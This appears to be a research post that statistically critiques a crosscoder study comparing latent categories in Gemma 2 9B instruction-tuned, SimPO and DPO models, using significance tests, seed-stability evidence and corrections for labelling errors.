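The paper gives each class as a percentage of a model's latents. These percentages fit whole numbers out of 112 and 89, slightly fewer than the 113 and 92 latents reported in its text. The counts and significance tests below are reconstructed from the percentages and don't appear in the paper.

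| Class | Instruction-tuned model | SimPO model | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialized capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

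The first column adds up to 111, so one latent in the instruction-tuned model seems to have no class. The published changes are changes in each class's share of latents, although the paper's captions label them as changes in latent counts. Only two classes gained latents, and each gained one. Information processing and format control lost latents but appear as increases, because the SimPO model has fewer latents overall. A class with the same number of latents in both models would appear to rise by 25.8% (112/89 − 1).

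A chi-square test measures whether the two columns differ more than chance would explain. It compares each observed count O with the count E expected if both models had the same mix of classes:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Of the 200 classified latents, 111 belong to the instruction-tuned model and 37 are in the safety class. If both models had the same mix of classes, the expected safety counts would be 20.5 for the instruction-tuned model and 16.5 for the other model. The observed counts are 18 and 19. Over all seven classes, χ² is about 2.2 with 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.9. Differences at least this large would therefore occur about 90% of the time if the mix were the same.

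The more striking percentages come from the individual categories, where the counts are too small for a chi-square test. Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one, gives these p-values:

| Category | Instruction-tuned model | SimPO model | Published change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% | 0.41 |
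| Template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% | 0.41 |
| Factual verification | 2 | 3 | +88.8% | 0.66 |
| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% | 0.38 |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | +57.3% | 0.51 |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% | 0.76 |
| Structured output generation | 8 | 4 | −37.1% | 0.55 |
| Query classification | 10 | 5 | −37.1% | 0.43 |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% | 0.39 |
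| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% | 0.39 |

Boughorbel and colleagues present these ten as some of the largest changes among 30 categories. We would expect picking the largest changes to produce a few low p-values, but none of the ten has one.

With counts this small, these tests could miss a large difference between the models, so they don't show that the models are the same. If one model has two instruction-following latents out of 112, the other would need eight out of 89, about five times the share, for a p-value below 0.05.

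The paper also applies the method to a version trained with DPO, another way of learning from preferred answers. The percentages for this version fit a total of 109 latents, and a chi-square test comparing it with the instruction-tuned model gives a statistic of about 1.5 and a p-value of 0.96. The paper describes DPO's changes as distinct from SimPO's and concludes that safety receives less attention. The safety count is 18 latents for the instruction-tuned model and 16 for the DPO model.

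### Would another training run find the same latents?

The paper counts all the model-specific latents that the two crosscoders found, so the difference between four and two is real for those crosscoders. But the paper's conclusions are about the language models, and a significance test is still relevant because another crosscoder trained on the same models would probably find different latents.

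Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched the latents of two autoencoders one to one, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK autoencoders than for those trained with an L1 penalty. The Gemma crosscoders are large and use a method related to TopK, but Paulo and Belrose didn't test crosscoders.

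Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One latent, for country abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 on detection, although its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A high label score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear in another run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives more reassuring results. The team trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. The average latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though the matching rule was looser and the dictionaries were smaller. Most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The labels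 for unstable latents also tended to describe surface patterns, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in each run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. This may be harmless for reconstructing activations, but it affects counts of latents.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) is the closest test of the Gemma result. It compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, using a crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model. A Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in two, and narrower latents for topics such as the status of Taiwan were also less consistent. Prominent differences thus seem to recur across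 training runs more reliably than narrow ones, and a category with two latents is about as narrow as a difference can be. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most latents exclusive to one model didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates that researchers then verify.

Retraining could change the number of latents in a small category. Suppose a model has ten possible latents for instruction following, and each training run has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. A run would find three on average. About 46% of the time, two runs on the same model would differ by at least two latents, as the published counts do. Latents that split from one concept may appear or disappear together, which would make the counts even less stable.

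Boughorbel and colleagues could measure this directly by training a second crosscoder on the instruction-tuned model with a new seed. Comparing its category counts with the first crosscoder's would show how much change to expect when the language model stays the same. Confidence intervals based only on the choice of documents wouldn't be enough, because they treat the trained autoencoders as fixed. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) derives such intervals for comparing dictionaries.

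### What one wrong label can do

Suppose Claude wrongly labelled one of the SimPO model's latents as instruction-following and missed one in the instruction-tuned model. Correcting both errors would change the counts from two in the instruction-tuned model and four in the SimPO model to three in each, and the published rise of 151.7% would shrink to 25.8%. The remaining rise would be due entirely to the models' different totals. If both errors went the other way, the corrected counts would be one and five, a rise of 529%. For hallucination detection, one correction in each model could change the counts from four and one to three and two, and the published fall of 68.5% would shrink to 16.1%.

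Such errors are likely because several categories overlap. Instruction following includes detecting "formatting requirements", template following adapts output to specified formats, and structured output generation formats responses as lists or tables. Latent 7,041, the invented latent for numbered lists, could belong to any of the three. These categories contain 2, 2 and 8 latents in the instruction-tuned model and 4, 4 and 4 in the SimPO model, a total of 12 in each. Two rises of 151.7% and a fall of 37.1% could therefore come entirely from how Claude divided 12 similar latents in each model.

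Factual verification and hallucination detection also overlap, since both involve checking whether statements are accurate. The published change is +88.8% for one category and −68.5% for the other. Together, they have six latents in one model and four in the other.

### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often an annotator makes mistakes, they can estimate the true size of a category. Sensitivity is the share of true members that the annotator files in the category, and specificity is the share of other latents that it correctly leaves out. If p is the true share of latents in the category, the observed share q is

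q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges and estimates their error rates from examples with known correct answers.

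Small categories are vulnerable to labelling errors because the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) applies to every latent outside the category. The table shows the published shares for instruction following, 1.79% and 4.49%, corrected for these errors assuming a sensitivity of 0.8. The second column gives the number of latents that would be labelled as instruction following by mistake if neither model had any real instruction-following latents.

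| False-positive rate | Mistakes expected (instruction-tuned, SimPO) | Corrected share, instruction-tuned | Corrected share, SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0, 0 | 2.2% | 5.6% | +152% |
| 1% | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0% | 4.4% | +345% |
| 3% | 3.4, 2.7 | Below zero | 1.9% | Undefined |

At a 3% false-positive rate, mistakes alone would put about three latents per model in the category, so the observed counts of two and four could occur even if neither model had any real instruction-following latents. The negative share means that the observed count is lower than these error rates predict, either by chance or because the assumed rates are wrong. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a classifier with a specificity of 0.968, so any observed share below 3.2% became zero. At the same specificity, the instruction-tuned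 model's 1.79% would also become zero.

A false-positive rate of 1% is plausible. GPT-4 and the students in Guo and colleagues' study disagreed on 21% of latents, even though they had only five categories to choose from. If Claude put 21% of latents in the wrong category and the mistakes were spread evenly over the other 29 categories, each would receive about 0.7% of the latents that belong elsewhere. Broad categories would receive more than this average.

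The table also uses the same error rates for Claude's labels on both models' latents. If Claude had no false positives for the instruction-tuned model but a false-positive rate of 3% for the SimPO model, the corrected shares would be 2.2% and 1.9%, a fall of 13% instead of a rise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for two models can seriously bias a comparison when the rates differ. The bias is worst when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the correction formula divides by it.

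Estimating the error rates adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with only 32 people without HIV. Checking the annotator on a small category therefore requires many latents that don't belong to it.

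The small counts would leave the corrected shares uncertain even if the error rates were known exactly. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, the SimPO model's corrected share is 4.4%. Its standard error is 2.8 percentage points if the model's 89 latents are treated as a sample of those that other training runs might find.

### Checking a sample by hand

Researchers can also correct the total directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a person checks a random sample of n items, and the average error in that sample corrects the machine's result for the remaining N:

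estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_i) − (1/n) Σ ( f(x_i) − y_i )

Here f is 1 if the language model puts a latent in the category and 0 if not, and y is the person's answer. The first sum covers the unchecked latents and the second covers the checked ones. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √( σ²_error / n + σ²_f / N )

where σ²_error is the variance of f − y in the checked sample and σ²_f is the variance of the language model's answers. The method doesn't assume that the language model is accurate, but a more accurate one gives a narrower interval.

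Suppose a language model assigns 3.0% of a dictionary's 16,384 latents to "instruction following". A person checks 500 random latents and assigns nine to that category. The model assigned 15 of the same 500, including eight of the person's nine. Its average error is (15 − 9)/500, or 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 3.0% gives a corrected share of 1.8%, with an interval from 0.7% to 2.9%.

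The 500 human answers alone also give 1.8%, with an interval from 0.6% to 3.0%. The language model's other 15,884 answers therefore add almost nothing, because seven false positives and one missed latent are a lot of errors for a category with nine members in the sample. If the model had made only one error of each kind and had put 1.8% of the remaining latents in the category, the interval would be about half as wide.

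The sample has to be random, a comparison between models needs a sample from each, and the person labelling the sample shouldn't see the language model's category first. The method corrects only annotation errors, so another training run could still give a different result.

The Gemma study doesn't need sampling, because one person could categorise all 205 latents in about 17 hours at five minutes each. Comparing their categories with a second person's would show how much the result depends on who does the sorting.

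### Comparison with the LMArena scores

The paper compares its categories with the change in LMArena score from the instruction-tuned model to the SimPO model. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. Some of them include style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The manuscript on the institute's website and the September 2025 version of the paper give different figures:

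| Test area | Manuscript, style control | September 2025, no style control | September 2025, style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +19 | +20 | +15 |
| Instruction following | +14 | +12 | +8 |
| Coding | +11 | +19 | +6 |
| Mathematics | +11 | +10 | −12 |
| German | +26 | +34 | +27 |
| Chinese | +30 | +40 | +27 |

Boughorbel and colleagues write that the LMArena scores reflect the decline in technical latents. The mathematics score with style control did fall, by 12 points. But coding scores rose in all three columns, although the number of latents for code generation fell from seven to four. Coding fits the claim only if rising by less than the overall score counts as a decline. By that standard, instruction following also declined in all three columns, even though it has the largest published increase in latents.

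The gains in German and Chinese match the reported increase in linguistic latents, but that increase is a single latent. The team notes that Japanese and Korean scores fell and that the latents didn't show this, possibly because the crosscoder's training text contained too little of either language. None of these comparisons is a strong test, since the score differences are small and the tables give no margins of error.

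### Results that don't depend on the percentages

The direct comparison is probably the study's most informative result about SimPO. A crosscoder with over 100,000 latents had none specific to either model, which suggests that SimPO changed how the model uses existing representations more than it added new ones. The team acknowledges that the crosscoder could have missed small differences.

The comparisons with the base model also show that about one latent in a thousand is specific to each tuned model. Many of these latents have labels that make sense for a chatbot, such as refusing requests, filtering sexual content and describing itself. Minder and colleagues found similar latents in Gemma 2 2B and showed that adding chat-specific latents to the base model's activations brought its output closer to the chat model's. The Gemma 2 9B labels are unchecked, but they are reasonable candidates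 for further tests, which other researchers could run with the crosscoders and data that Boughorbel and colleagues have released.

The authors acknowledge two limits. They studied only two pairs of models, so the patterns may not hold for others, and their analysis "cannot definitively establish causal relationships" between the latents and performance. They are less cautious in the discussion, where they say the 151.7% increase explains why SimPO often gives well-structured answers. The category has only four latents, so researchers could test that claim by switching them off and checking whether the answers become less structured.
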